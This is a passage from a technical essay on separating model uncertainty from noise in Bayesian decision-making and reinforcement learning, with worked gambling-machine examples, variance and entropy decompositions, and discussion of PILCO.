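The agent gets this saving only if it sees the first cost and can react to it. An agent that must commit to the fixed machine for all ten plays pays either 0 or 100, which again averages 50.

An action that looks bad in the short run can be worth taking for what the agent may learn from it. Suppose the agent believes that the fixed machine is set to "always 10" with probability 0.9. A single play then costs 9 on average, against 5 for the alternative. But if the first play costs 10, the agent can switch to the alternative for the other nine, for a total of 55. Trying the machine first therefore costs $0.9 \cdot 55 = 49.5$ on average over ten plays, slightly less than the 50 for using only the alternative. A coin machine that charged 10 nine times in ten would never be worth playing, because the result of one play wouldn't help predict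 the next.

This agent never divides its uncertainty into two parts. The recursion uses predictive probabilities and updated beliefs, and the difference between the machines comes from how the belief changes. The idleness argument therefore still holds if it is amended to say that an ideal Bayesian agent needs only the predictive distribution over whole sequences of events under every policy.

Few agents can do the computation exactly. Suppose each machine charges 10 or 0 with an unknown probability, and the agent records its belief as the number of tens and zeros seen on each machine. After 100 plays, there are 176,851 possible records with two machines and about $5 \times 10^{21}$ with ten. Exact computation is far from feasible for a turbine with continuous measurements and a neural network model.

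Separating model uncertainty from noise helps an agent that cannot plan over future beliefs. Suppose the known alternative costs 4.9 per play instead of 5. An agent that plans as if its belief will never change expects an average cost of 5 per play on either machine, so it always takes the alternative, for a total cost of 49 over ten plays. Bayes-adaptive planning on the fixed machine would have an expected total cost of about 27. A simple fix is to subtract a bonus from the estimated cost of an uncertain action. If the bonus depends on total variance, which is 25 for both machines, the agent tries the fixed machine but also keeps playing the coin machine, from which it learns nothing. If the bonus depends only on the variance due to model uncertainty, it is zero for the coin machine and drops to zero for the fixed machine after one play.

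A bonus for model uncertainty is a rough guide to the value of learning, because information has value only if some possible result would change what the agent does next. Suppose a machine costs either 10 on every play or 6 on every play, with equal probability, and an alternative costs 5. The agent doesn't know which cost is the true one, but the alternative is better either way, so finding out has no value. The bonus may still lead the agent to test the machine, at an expected cost of 8, which is 3 more than the alternative.

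Future learning can affect the right decision even when the agent does nothing to seek it. The National Academies panel cites a 1995 study by Veneziano on earthquake design. If the estimated hazard at a site will stay constant over a project's lifetime, the designer should use only the present mean estimate. If new research may change the estimate, the designer should allow for that, because a rise past a regulatory limit forces an expensive retrofit, while a fall brings only a modest gain. For example, if a retrofit costs 30 and new research has a 40 per cent chance of requiring one, spending 8 on extra strength now avoids an expected cost of 12. If the same uncertainty were pure noise, the estimate would never change and the retrofit would never be required. The decision therefore depends on how much of today's uncertainty research will resolve within the project's lifetime, which may be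 much less than the total model uncertainty. The panel considers this amount too demanding to compute in practice and suggests using the spread between experts' mean estimates as an imperfect substitute.

### From dual control to Bayesian reinforcement learning

Control theorists worked on this problem before reinforcement learning became a field. In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum introduced the term "dual control" for it. Each control input steers the system and also yields information about it that can improve later inputs. Dynamic programming over the controller's information solves the problem in principle, but the computation is feasible only in small cases.

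In the late 1990s Richard Dearden, Nir Friedman and Stuart Russell addressed the question in reinforcement learning. Their agent kept a probability distribution over the long-run value of each action and estimated how much it would gain from discovering that the action it currently rated best was not the best. In 2000 Malcolm Strens proposed a method that requires less computation, now known as posterior sampling and commonly used for exploration. The agent draws one model from the posterior, follows the best policy for that model for a while, and then draws again. Michael Duff's 2002 doctoral thesis described the full planning problem as a Bayes-adaptive MDP and developed approximate ways to solve it.

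The 2015 survey by Ghavamzadeh and colleagues sorts the methods by what the probability distribution covers. Model-based methods place it over the environment's dynamics, while model-free methods place it over value functions or policies. A prior lets a designer include existing knowledge. For example, an online shop can start by assuming that a customer who buys one product of a brand will probably like others. The prior also prevents a few early observations from shifting the estimates too much. The survey lists two drawbacks as well. A suitable representation for the prior is difficult to choose, and planning over the agent's information takes extra computation.

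### Known and unknown odds

Many people would treat the two gambling machines differently even for a single play. The economist Frank Knight argued in 1921 that "risk", where the odds can be measured, differs in kind from "uncertainty", where they cannot. Daniel Ellsberg later used this distinction to challenge expected utility directly.

An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on drawing red than on drawing black for the same prize. Many of the same people would rather bet on "black or yellow", which covers exactly 60 balls, than on "red or yellow". No single assignment of probabilities is consistent with both choices. The first implies $P(\text{red}) > P(\text{black})$, but the second implies $P(\text{red}) + P(\text{yellow}) < P(\text{black}) + P(\text{yellow})$, which simplifies to $P(\text{red}) < P(\text{black})$.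 This preference for known odds is called ambiguity aversion.

Economists have proposed decision rules that permit it. Denti and Pomatto, in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derive one of them, "smooth ambiguity preferences", from a set of axioms. The value of an option $f$ is

$$V(f) = \int \phi\left( \int u(f)\, dp \right) d\mu(p)$$

Here the inner integral is the expected utility under one model $p$, and the outer one averages over the belief $\mu$ after the function $\phi$ has transformed each result. If $\phi$ is a straight line, the two averages merge and the rule becomes ordinary expected utility. A concave $\phi$ penalises disagreement between models. With costs counted linearly inside and an exponential $\phi$ with parameter $\theta = 0.1$, the rule becomes

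$$\frac{1}{\theta} \log \sum_m b(m)\, e^{\theta\, \mathbb{E}[C \mid m]}$$

The coin machine has one model with a mean cost of 5, so its value is 5. The fixed machine has two models with mean costs of 10 and 0, so its value is 6.20. An agent using this rule would choose the coin machine, while an ordinary exponential-utility agent would assign 6.20 to both.

Other decision rules replace the single belief with several probability distributions over models, which Marinacci describes as the non-Bayesian approach. A cautious agent might allow any probability between 0.3 and 0.7 for the "always 10" setting and plan for the least favourable, 0.7, which gives the fixed machine a cost of 7. Rigter connects robust methods in reinforcement learning with Knight's view because they use a set of possible MDPs without ranking them by likelihood. These methods usually look for the policy with the best average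 performance in the worst MDP of the set. This guards against model uncertainty but is neutral towards noise, which suits a policy that will run enough times for the noise to average out. However, one very unlikely MDP can determine the whole policy.

Whether such aversion is rational remains disputed. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, defends it by pointing out that many reasonable people do not wish to follow the axioms behind expected utility, and that their choices are deliberate and follow a definite rule. Another argument is that expected utility treats equal probabilities the same way, however strong or weak the evidence for them. Thousands of past plays might support the probability of one half for the coin machine. For the fixed machine, one half may reflect only that the agent has no reason to favour either setting, and another equally ignorant agent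 might have chosen 0.3.

The covered coin counts against aversion to all epistemic uncertainty, but it is compatible with aversion to poorly supported probabilities. A person who dislikes unknown odds can still bet calmly on the coin, because the odds of a fair flip are known even after the flip. The example is still a problem for the smooth rule. If a fair coin had determined the fixed machine's setting, the odds would be well supported, but the rule would still impose a penalty of 6.20 whenever the designer treated the two settings as separate models.

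Howard Raiffa gave a stronger objection in 1961. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, red or black in an unknown proportion, and the agent may choose which colour to bet on. If it chooses by tossing a fair coin, it wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains. The agent therefore has no reason to pay extra for an urn with a known 50–50 mix. The argument does not apply to the fixed machine, where the agent cannot choose which side wins.

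Sequential decisions cause more trouble for an agent that judges each bet by its worst possible odds. In the three-colour urn example, such an agent holds a ticket on "red or yellow", which could win with a probability as low as one third, and pays a small fee to swap it for "black or yellow", which wins with probability two thirds. Someone then draws a ball and announces only whether it is yellow. If it is, either ticket wins. If it isn't, the new ticket wins only on black, which might have probability zero, while the original wins on red, which has probability at least one third, so the agent pays a second fee to swap back. In both cases it would have done better to keep its first ticket. Defenders of ambiguity aversion can require the agent to stick to its original plan or to update its beliefs in a way that preserves that plan, but both complicate the backward recursion that makes planning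 tractable. Marinacci restricts his treatment to static choices.

A designer of automatic controllers can justify extra caution about model uncertainty without settling what rationality requires of people. The equation at the start of this section assumes the exact posterior, but a real controller's posterior is an approximation, often from a handful of networks. Extra caution can serve as a margin for errors in that approximation. Unlike a basic dislike of unknown odds, this reason can be tested, because the caution should improve performance on the real machine, and it weakens as the approximation improves.

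### More data or a better machine

The idleness argument also assumes a fixed list of actions. An operator can often gather more information or change the equipment, and these remedies address different sources of uncertainty. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) gives the example of an attack detector that produces false alarms. Research can establish how often they occur, but reducing uncertainty about whether one will occur today requires a more reliable detector or an independent second one. The report adds that research can also increase uncertainty by revealing problems nobody had considered.

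An example from structural engineering shows how the choice of remedy depends on the split between model uncertainty and noise. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) consider a structure that fails when the load exceeds its strength. Both are normally distributed, strength with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and load with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4, which gives a failure probability of 0.0027. They note that engineers rarely know these parameters exactly, so the failure probability is itself uncertain.

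Suppose the mean strength is either 45 or 55, with equal probability. The failure probability is about 0.0101 in the weak case and 0.0006 in the strong one, for an average of 0.0054. If the regulator's limit is 0.001, the average is too high. Testing the material would show which case applies, and half the time the engineer could build the structure as designed. If the same predictive failure probability came entirely from known variation in load and strength, testing would not help and the engineer would have to strengthen the design. Li and colleagues recommend analysing which uncertain parameters affect the failure probability most, so that engineers collect data on those first.

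Separating the two kinds of uncertainty helps an engineer see that testing is an option. The engineer can then use expected utility to compare testing with strengthening, just as the Bayes-adaptive agent compared a trial play with the alternative. With this use in mind, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise, so the classification is a modelling choice.

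This flexibility becomes a problem when a decision rule penalises one category more than the other. The National Academies panel compares two ways to describe earthquakes at a poorly understood site. One treats them as random events at a constant rate, while the other uses faults whose number, position and size are unknown. Both give about the same total uncertainty and mean hazard, but far more of the uncertainty counts as epistemic in the second. A designer who relies on the mean reaches the same decision either way. One who relies on the median across candidate models, or on a pessimistic percentile, may reach a different decision merely because the analyst chose a more detailed model. This matters in practice, since Hickey's *Alternative metrics for design decisions* finds that treating the sources separately can lead to different designs.

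A designer can limit this arbitrariness by tying the labels to data that someone could collect before the decision. Young classes some model uncertainty as removable only by data from a different source. An operator who has logs from a calm site and worries about storms should therefore take measurements at a stormy site instead of logging the calm one for another year.

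## Splitting the uncertainty of a single prediction

An operator deciding whether to take more measurements needs to know how much of a forecast's uncertainty comes from the model. Researchers usually measure that part with either variance or entropy. Both methods require the separate forecasts of the candidate models, because averaging them mixes the sources of uncertainty.

### The variance split

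Suppose that model $m$ predicts an outcome $y$ with mean $\mu_m$ and variance $\sigma_m^2$. The mean of $y^2$ under that model is then $\sigma_m^2 + \mu_m^2$. Averaging this over the agent's belief and subtracting the square of the overall mean $\bar\mu$ gives the variance of the averaged forecast:

$$\operatorname{Var}(y) = \mathbb{E}_m\left[\sigma_m^2 + \mu_m^2\right] - \bar\mu^2 = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_m\left[\sigma_m^2\right]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_m(\mu_m)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

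The law of total variance splits a prediction's variance into two parts. The average of the models' variances measures the noise, and the variance of their means measures the model uncertainty.

If three equally likely models have means 2, 4 and 6 and variances 1, 1 and 4, the overall mean is 4. The epistemic variance is $(4 + 0 + 4)/3 = 2.67$, the aleatoric variance is $(1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2$, and the total is 4.67. If the three models are a sample from a larger posterior rather than the agent's whole belief, the usual correction is to divide by 2 instead of 3, which gives an estimated epistemic variance of 4.

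The aleatoric figure of 2 is an average over the belief. No model in the example has a noise variance of 2, and if the third model is right, the noise variance is 4. This split therefore counts uncertainty about the noise level as noise.

### The entropy split

Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is from its probabilities alone, ignoring the size of the numbers:

$$H(y) = -\sum_y p(y) \log p(y)$$

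A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit when the logarithm has base 2, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged forecast, and the aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual models' forecasts. The difference between them is the epistemic part:

$$I(y; m) = H(y \mid D) - \mathbb{E}_m\left[H(y \mid m)\right]$$

Information theorists call this quantity the mutual information between the outcome and the model. Because $p(y \mid D)$ is the average of the models' forecasts, the formula rearranges to

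$$I(y; m) = \mathbb{E}_m\left[\sum_y p(y \mid m) \log \frac{p(y \mid m)}{p(y \mid D)}\right]$$

which is the average relative entropy of each model's forecast from the averaged one. It is never negative, and it is zero only if all the models make the same forecast.

Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals the expected drop in the entropy of the belief after the agent sees $y$. *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) derives the split from this expected drop. For one play of the coin machine, the total entropy is 1 bit, the average entropy within models is also 1 bit, and the mutual information is 0. For the fixed machine, these values are 1, 0 and 1. Its mutual information is 1 bit because one play settles a yes-or-no question about its setting.

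For continuous outcomes, an integral replaces the sum. If the three models in the example make normally distributed forecasts, the total entropy is about 2.15 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), the aleatoric part is 1.65 and the mutual information is 0.50. The mutual information is 23 per cent of the total entropy, but this ratio depends on the currency unit, so it should not be read as the epistemic share of the uncertainty. Recording the outcome in cents instead of euros adds 4.61 nats to both the total and aleatoric entropies and leaves the mutual information at 0.50. The epistemic share of the variance is 57 per cent in either unit.

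Entropy is easier to handle when the outcome is one of a few categories. *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (2025) computes the mutual information for an ensemble by averaging the members' predicted probabilities, taking the entropy of that average, and subtracting the average of the members' own entropies. Variance requires numerical outcomes, so *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) treats each category as a separate 0-or-1 outcome, splits its variance, and adds up the results. Mutual information is more commonly used for categories, though *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) disputes that it is an appropriate measure.

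### When the two splits disagree

The variance split compares only the models' means, so it misses any other difference between their forecasts. For example, suppose a machine has two equally likely settings. Under setting A, each play costs 0 or 10 with equal probability. Under setting B, it costs 15 with probability 0.2 and 2.5 with probability 0.8. Both settings have a mean of 5 and a variance of 25, so the epistemic variance is zero. But the two settings have no possible cost in common, so a single play reveals the setting, and the mutual information is 1 bit. An agent that only minimizes average cost can ignore the difference, but it matters to an agent that must never pay more than 12, because a play under setting B can cost 15.

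The two measures disagree in the opposite direction when expensive events are rare. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be free or to charge 1,000 once in every hundred plays on average. The mean costs per play under the two models are 0 and 10, so the epistemic variance is 25, the same as for the fixed machine. The mutual information is only 0.005 bits, because the next play will almost certainly cost nothing under either model, and the agent can expect to learn very little from it.

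*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) argues that such disagreements are not contradictions. It derives measures of both kinds of uncertainty from the loss function that scores the forecasts. Squared error leads to the variance split and logarithmic loss to the entropy split, so the two splits measure different properties of the same set of models. Epistemic variance is suited to estimating how far an agent's expected cost could be wrong, and mutual information to choosing what the agent observes next.

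Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026), in *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning*, tested how much this matters for choosing observations. In their hardest task, an ensemble of eight networks predicts the positions of five particles, each of which starts in one of two valleys and may be shaken into the other. The forecast can therefore have two peaks per particle. The ensemble started with 100 labelled examples and chose 50 more in each of 20 rounds. Choosing by an approximation to mutual information gave a final test loss (negative log-likelihood, where lower is better) of 71, against 122 for epistemic variance and 518 for random choice. On another task, with a single number to predict, the losses were much closer, at 1.99 for mutual information and 2.06 for variance. All three of their benchmarks are synthetic and have forecasts with several peaks,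 where variance should do worst.

### Estimating the parts from samples

Some networks output $\mu_m$ and $\sigma_m^2$ directly. Many other models only produce random outcomes, so we have to draw several models and then several outcomes from each to estimate these values. This is called nested sampling.

This introduces a bias. Draw a model at random, draw $N$ independent outcomes from it, and average them. Applying the law of total variance to that average $\bar y$ gives

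$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar y) = \operatorname{Var}_m(\mu_m) + \frac{1}{N}\, \mathbb{E}_m\left[\sigma_m^2\right]$$

The variance of the estimated means therefore overstates the epistemic variance by the aleatoric variance divided by $N$. In the three-model example with $N = 2$, the variance of the means is $2.67 + 1 = 3.67$. On the coin machine, which has no model uncertainty, 25 plays per model produce an apparent epistemic variance of $25/25 = 1$.

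The bias can go unnoticed because the total may still be correct. If the program divides by $N$ instead of $N - 1$ when computing each model's variance, it understates the noise by exactly as much as it overstates the model uncertainty.

Depeweg and colleagues use nested sampling in their policy search. On an industrial simulator, they draw 50 models, run 25 roll-outs on each, and use the uncorrected variance of the 25-roll-out averages as their estimate of epistemic variance. This estimate also includes one twenty-fifth of the noise variance. The error is negligible when the two variances are similar, but if the noise variance is a hundred times the epistemic variance, the estimate is five times too high. A penalty meant only for model uncertainty would then mostly penalise noise.

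The obvious correction is to estimate the noise variance from the same samples, divide it by $N$ and subtract it. This estimate is right on average but can be negative when the epistemic variance is small. *Computing the variance of a conditional expectation via non-nested Monte Carlo* (2016) describes an alternative that is also unbiased and needs only three outcomes per repetition. One version draws $y_1$ and $y_2$ from the same model and $y_3$ from a separately drawn model, then averages $y_1(y_2 - y_3)$ over many repetitions. The average is 25 on the fixed machine, where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are always equal, and 0 on the coin machine, where all three outcomes are independent.

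Variance is a convenient case because the bias in estimating it has a simple form. *On the Pitfalls of Nested Monte Carlo* (2016) proves that no general nested scheme is unbiased for every function of a mean that must itself be estimated. *Nested Multilevel Monte Carlo with Preintegration for Efficient Risk Estimation* (2026) states that the leading term of the bias shrinks as $1/N$ in the risk-estimation problems it studies, so halving that term takes twice as many samples per model.

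Estimating entropy is harder still. Depeweg and colleagues infer the density around each sampled outcome from the distance to its 25th nearest neighbour. They chose this method because it is fast and works well in low dimensions, but they warn that entropy is difficult to estimate in high dimensions. Guilhoto and colleagues avoid sampling by computing a lower bound on the mutual information, but their formula requires each network's forecast to be a mixture of normal distributions.

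### Where each kind of model keeps the two parts

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, under which nearby inputs tend to have similar outputs. Data narrow the distribution close to the observed inputs and leave it wide elsewhere. The variance of the function's value at an input is the model uncertainty there. The noise is a separate normally distributed term, usually with the same variance everywhere. Suppose the function's value at some input has a prior variance of 4 and the noise variance is 1. After $n$ measurements at that input, the noise variance is still 1, but the model uncertainty has fallen to $1/(\tfrac14 + n)$, which is 0.8 after one measurement and about 0.01 after a hundred.

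The 2023 tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* makes the same split for linear regression by subtracting the noise variance from the total. Its claim that the noise variance has nothing to do with the epistemic uncertainty is misleading, because the model learns less from noisier data. With a noise variance of 4 in the example above, a hundred measurements would leave a model uncertainty of 0.04 instead of 0.01.

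The network that Depeweg and colleagues use as a dynamics model is a Bayesian neural network with latent variables. It predicts

$$y = f(x, z; W) + \epsilon$$

where $x$ is the input, $W$ the network's weights, $z$ the random extra input and $\epsilon$ the noise added to the output. The spread of the posterior over $W$ is the model uncertainty, while $z$ and $\epsilon$ produce the noise. Because $z$ passes through the network together with $x$, the noise can change its size and shape from one input to another. It can even have two peaks, for example when a gust either does or does not trip a turbine's brake. A standard Gaussian process can't represent noise of this kind.

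The variance split can be computed directly from an ensemble of networks that each output a mean and a variance. The average of the variances is the noise, and the variance of the means is the model uncertainty. With five equally weighted networks, the mutual information can never exceed $\log 5$, or 1.61 nats, however large the model uncertainty is, because identifying one network out of five requires at most that much information.

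Training a network to predict variance can make a poor fit look like noise, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains. The usual loss for a target $y$, given a predicted mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, is $\tfrac12 \log \sigma^2 + (y - \mu)^2 / 2\sigma^2$. The size of its gradient with respect to the mean is the error divided by the predicted variance. An error of 2 gives a gradient of size 2 if the predicted variance is 1, but only 0.5 if it is 4. A network that fits some region badly can therefore raise its predicted variance there and stop improving the fit. The survey's remedy is to reweight the loss so that points in such regions keep more of their influence.

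A single bell curve causes a similar error if the distribution of true outcomes has two peaks, because the network has to widen the curve to cover both. To avoid this, each member of Guilhoto and colleagues' ensemble outputs a mixture of several bell curves.

An evidential network estimates both parts by itself. It outputs the parameters of a distribution over the unknown mean and variance of the outcome, usually a normal-inverse-gamma distribution. If $a$ and $b$ are the parameters that govern the variance, the expected noise is $b/(a-1)$. Another parameter, $\nu$, acts like a count of the observations behind the mean, and the model uncertainty is the expected noise divided by $\nu$. With $a = 3$, $b = 4$ and $\nu = 0.75$, the noise is 2 and the model uncertainty is 2.67, the same split as in the three-model example. This takes much less computation than an ensemble or repeated sampling.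 But the estimate of model uncertainty depends on how well the network learned to set $\nu$ in training, because there are no other predictions to compare with its own.

*Echoes of Socratic Doubt* (Stutts, Erricolo and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to a network that estimates the return of each action in small video games. It measures noise by the gap between the predicted 5th and 95th percentiles of the return, and model uncertainty by the uncertainty in those two predictions. The agent explores by adding random variation to its estimates in proportion to the model uncertainty, and it can also subtract a penalty for noise.

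### Choosing what to measure next

Active learning tests whether a split is useful, because a learner that separates model uncertainty from noise should choose more informative data. Depeweg and colleagues compared three learners on three artificial tasks. Two used the same kind of Bayesian network, with latent variables and two hidden layers of 20 units, but one chose the inputs with the highest mutual information and the other chose those with the highest total entropy. The third, a Gaussian process, also chose by total entropy. With the same noise everywhere, total entropy and model uncertainty rank the inputs identically, so the Gaussian process needs no split.

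The heteroscedastic task has noise whose size depends on the input:

$$y = 7 \sin x + 3\left|\cos(x/2)\right| \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is standard normal noise. The starting data were 750 points clustered around $x = -4$, 0 and 4, with few in between. The network's mutual information was highest in the sparse gaps, while its total entropy failed to pick them out.

In the bimodal task, $y$ is either $10 \sin x$ or $10 \cos x$, with equal probability, plus standard normal noise. The 750 starting points lay between $-0.5$ and 2 and became sparser towards the right. The estimated model uncertainty rose in the same direction. The estimated noise was correctly lowest near $x = 0.79$, where the two curves cross and the two peaks in the distribution of $y$ merge.

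In the wet-chicken task, a canoeist on a river five units wide and five long earns more the closer he gets to a waterfall at the end, but if he goes over, he starts again at the beginning. Near the edge, his next position is either close by or all the way back. The network had to predict that position, starting with data from 7,500 random moves. Its model uncertainty was highest in one corner by the waterfall, although data were scarcest in a different corner, so a learner guided by model uncertainty would sample a different place from one guided by scarcity. Depeweg and colleagues explain that movement near the waterfall is harder to learn and so takes more data.

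In each of 150 rounds, a learner saw 50 random candidate inputs, chose 5, received their outcomes and retrained from scratch. The researchers repeated every experiment five times and measured the log-likelihood on separate test data, where higher is better:

| Task | Network, mutual information | Network, total entropy | Gaussian process, total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heteroscedastic | −1.79 ± 0.03 | −1.92 ± 0.03 | −2.09 ± 0.02 |
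| Bimodal | −2.04 ± 0.01 | −2.06 ± 0.02 | −2.86 ± 0.01 |
| Wet-chicken | 1.18 ± 0.16 | 0.57 ± 0.20 | −3.22 ± 0.03 |

Only the comparison between the two network columns tests the split, because the Gaussian process also differs in the noise it can represent. The gain of 0.61 on the wet-chicken task means the learner using mutual information gave the test outcomes about 1.8 times as much probability density, as a geometric average. The gain of 0.13 on the heteroscedastic task corresponds to a factor of about 1.14.

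On the bimodal task, the two networks scored almost the same. Depeweg and colleagues point out that total entropy and mutual information both rise towards the right, so both learners look for data in the same places. There was also little room to improve, since even a forecaster that knew the true process would score only about −2.03. Nobody can predict which of the two curves the next outcome will follow.

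The experiments don't include a learner that picks inputs at random. When noise varies across inputs, total entropy may do worse than random choice because it leads the learner to pick the noisiest inputs. Part of the measured gain could therefore come from comparison with a weak baseline. Guilhoto and colleagues did include random choice, and in their particle task even epistemic variance easily outperformed it.

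### The inference method changes the split

Depeweg and colleagues approximate the posterior with independent normal distributions over the weights and latent variables, which they adjust to match the true posterior closely. A setting $\alpha$, unrelated to the level of CVaR, determines how the method measures closeness. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the method becomes variational Bayes, a standard technique that tends to give narrow approximations because it penalises including values that the posterior makes unlikely. At $\alpha = 1$, the method mainly penalises leaving out values that the posterior allows, so the approximations are wider.

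The 2017 paper checked its results against Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow simulation method that draws from the true posterior if it runs for long enough. The comparison discarded the first 500,000 draws and kept every tenth of the next 200,000. On the heteroscedastic and bimodal tasks, the split resembled the one from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo at $\alpha = 1$ but not at lower values. As $\alpha$ approached 0, the split attributed more of the uncertainty to the latent variable, and the model uncertainty vanished. The same network and data can therefore yield plenty of model uncertainty or almost none, depending on $\alpha$, a setting of the fitting procedure. The evidence for $\alpha = 1$ is limited to a comparison of plots on two toy problems, and the paper says that the preference needs further study.

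Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks*, trace the difficulty to the model itself. (Doshi-Velez is also an author of the work by Depeweg and colleagues.) In the simplest case the prediction is $W(x + z)$, where $x$ is the input and $z$ is a latent value. Replacing $W$ with $W/C$ and $z$ with $(C - 1)x + Cz$ gives the same output for any non-zero $C$. With $W = 2$ and $C = \tfrac12$, the slope doubles to 4, and each latent value cancels half of its input. The model fits the training data just as well, but for a new input of 3 the program draws a fresh $z$ centred on zero, so the average prediction is 12 instead of 6.

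More data do not remove the ambiguity, because every new observation has its own latent value. Yacoby and colleagues prove for small networks that, as the amount of data grows, some wrong combination of weights and latent values almost surely becomes more probable than the true one. They leave open whether predictions averaged over the whole posterior are wrong in the same way.

Their remedy first starts the fitting from the weights of an ordinary trained network, with every latent value centred on zero, so that the weights have to explain the data first. It then penalises latent values that depend on the inputs or depart from their assumed distribution. On a synthetic task from Depeweg and colleagues, this initialisation alone raised the test log-likelihood from −2.34 to −1.97, and the penalties added nothing. On another task, with skewed noise, the penalties brought a small further gain,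 from −1.48 to −1.43. The remedy also gave splits closer to those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo than ordinary variational Bayes did. But Depeweg and colleagues had already found that variational Bayes gives poor splits, so it is unclear how much the remedy would improve on $\alpha = 1$.

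## From one prediction to a whole trajectory

An agent can correctly separate model uncertainty from noise at every step and still misjudge a whole trajectory. The environment draws new noise at each step, so good and bad luck partly cancel over time, but an error in the model persists and its effects add up.

Ten plays of either gambling machine cost 50 on average. The coin machine's plays are independent, so the variance of the total is $10 \cdot 25 = 250$. On the fixed machine the total is either 100 or 0, with a variance of 2,500. The difference comes from the covariances between plays:

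$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\sum_t c_t\Big) = \sum_t \operatorname{Var}(c_t) + 2\sum_{t<k} \operatorname{Cov}(c_t, c_k)$$

On the coin machine every covariance is zero, so the variance of the total cost is 250. On the fixed machine, if one play is costly, all of them are, so each of the 45 pairs of plays has a covariance of 25 and the variance of the total cost is $250 + 2 \cdot 45 \cdot 25 = 2{,}500$.

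Model uncertainty that accounts for little of the variance in one prediction can account for most of it over a long trajectory. Suppose a machine's noise has a variance of 25 per play, and the agent's uncertainty about the mean cost has a variance of 1. Model uncertainty then makes up 4 per cent of the variance of one play. Over $n$ plays, noise contributes $25n$ to the variance of the total cost, and model uncertainty contributes $n^2$. The two are equal at 25 plays, and at 100 plays model uncertainty makes up 80 per cent of the variance.

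A simulation reproduces this only if it keeps the same model throughout a roll-out. If a program redraws the fixed machine's setting before every play, the costs are independent, each either 10 or 0, and their total has a variance of 250. The program is then in effect simulating the coin machine, even though its forecast for each play and its mean total are both right.

If the unknown part of the model affects how the state moves, redrawing can distort the average cost as well. Suppose a cart drifts by an unknown distance $d$ per step, and the agent's belief about $d$ has mean 0 and variance 1. After ten steps the cart is at $10d$, which has variance 100. Redrawing $d$ at every step gives a variance of only 10. If the cost is the squared distance from the start, the expected cost at that step is therefore 100, but the simulated average is 10. Feedback reduces this error but doesn't remove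 it. With a controller that halves the cart's position before each drift, the variance settles at 4 if $d$ is fixed and at 1.33 if $d$ is redrawn at every step.

### PILCO and moment matching

PILCO, a policy search method that Marc Deisenroth and Carl Rasmussen published in 2011, makes this simplification. It plans with a distribution over dynamics models instead of a single fitted one, to reduce model bias when data are scarce. *Disentangling Sources of Uncertainty for Active Exploration* (Lines, 2019), a Cambridge master's dissertation that Rasmussen co-supervised, describes the procedure and tries to separate the uncertainties that PILCO merges.

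PILCO's dynamics model is a Gaussian process. The program starts from a normal distribution over starting states, which the policy extends to a joint distribution over states and actions. Passing that distribution through the Gaussian process gives a distribution over next states that is usually not normal. PILCO replaces it with the normal distribution that has the same mean and covariance, a step known as moment matching, and repeats the process up to the horizon. The cost function is

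$$C(x) = 1 - \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x_{\text{target}}\rVert^2}{2\sigma_c^2}\right)$$

which is near 0 close to the target and levels off at 1 far away. For a normal distribution over states, its expectation has an exact formula, and so does the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. PILCO can therefore improve the policy without simulating any random trajectories.

The covariance that PILCO passes from step to step combines noise and model uncertainty. At the next step, PILCO averages over all possible dynamics again, although, as Lines points out, only one of them is true. For the drifting cart, it would compute a variance of 10 instead of 100. This affects the policy because the expected cost depends on the spread of the states. Far from the target, a wider distribution puts more probability in the low-cost region, so PILCO favours uncertain states there, whether the uncertainty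 comes from noise or from the model.

To separate model uncertainty from noise, Lines needed to draw one dynamics function and use it for entire roll-outs. An exact draw from PILCO's Gaussian process would require infinitely many weights, so he approximated the process with 500 sine and cosine functions. He then drew 100 sets of weights, each defining one dynamics function, ran 100 roll-outs with each set, and applied the law of total variance to the cost at each time step.

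His last step was to add up the variances over time, which again ignores the persistence of the model uncertainty. On ten plays of the fixed machine, his method would find an epistemic variance of 25 at every step and report a total of 250. The program must not only keep the model fixed within each roll-out but also add up the costs within each roll-out before it computes any variance. Adding up the costs first also matters for noise in systems with a changing state, because a gust that displaces a turbine's rotor also affects the cost of the next few steps.

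Lines tested the method on three simulated balancing tasks and checked what share of his simulated trajectories stayed within two standard deviations of PILCO's forecast. For a correct normal forecast, the share would be about 95 per cent. The actual share was above 80 per cent for a pole on a cart and about 70 per cent for a two-link pendulum. For a double pendulum on a cart, which is a chaotic system, it had fallen to about 40 per cent by the end of the episode. PILCO's forecasts were therefore too narrow relative to Lines's simulations, as expected if they left out persistent errors. But the normal approximation and his replacement for the Gaussian process could also explain part of the gap.

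He also found that PILCO learned fastest when its policies had a high ratio of epistemic to total variance. On the two-link pendulum, average cost fell most when the ratio was highest. PILCO does not choose policies for this ratio, so the correlation doesn't establish that seeking a high ratio would speed up learning. A policy that visits unfamiliar states could cause both the high ratio and the faster learning.

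### Redrawing or keeping the model in PETS

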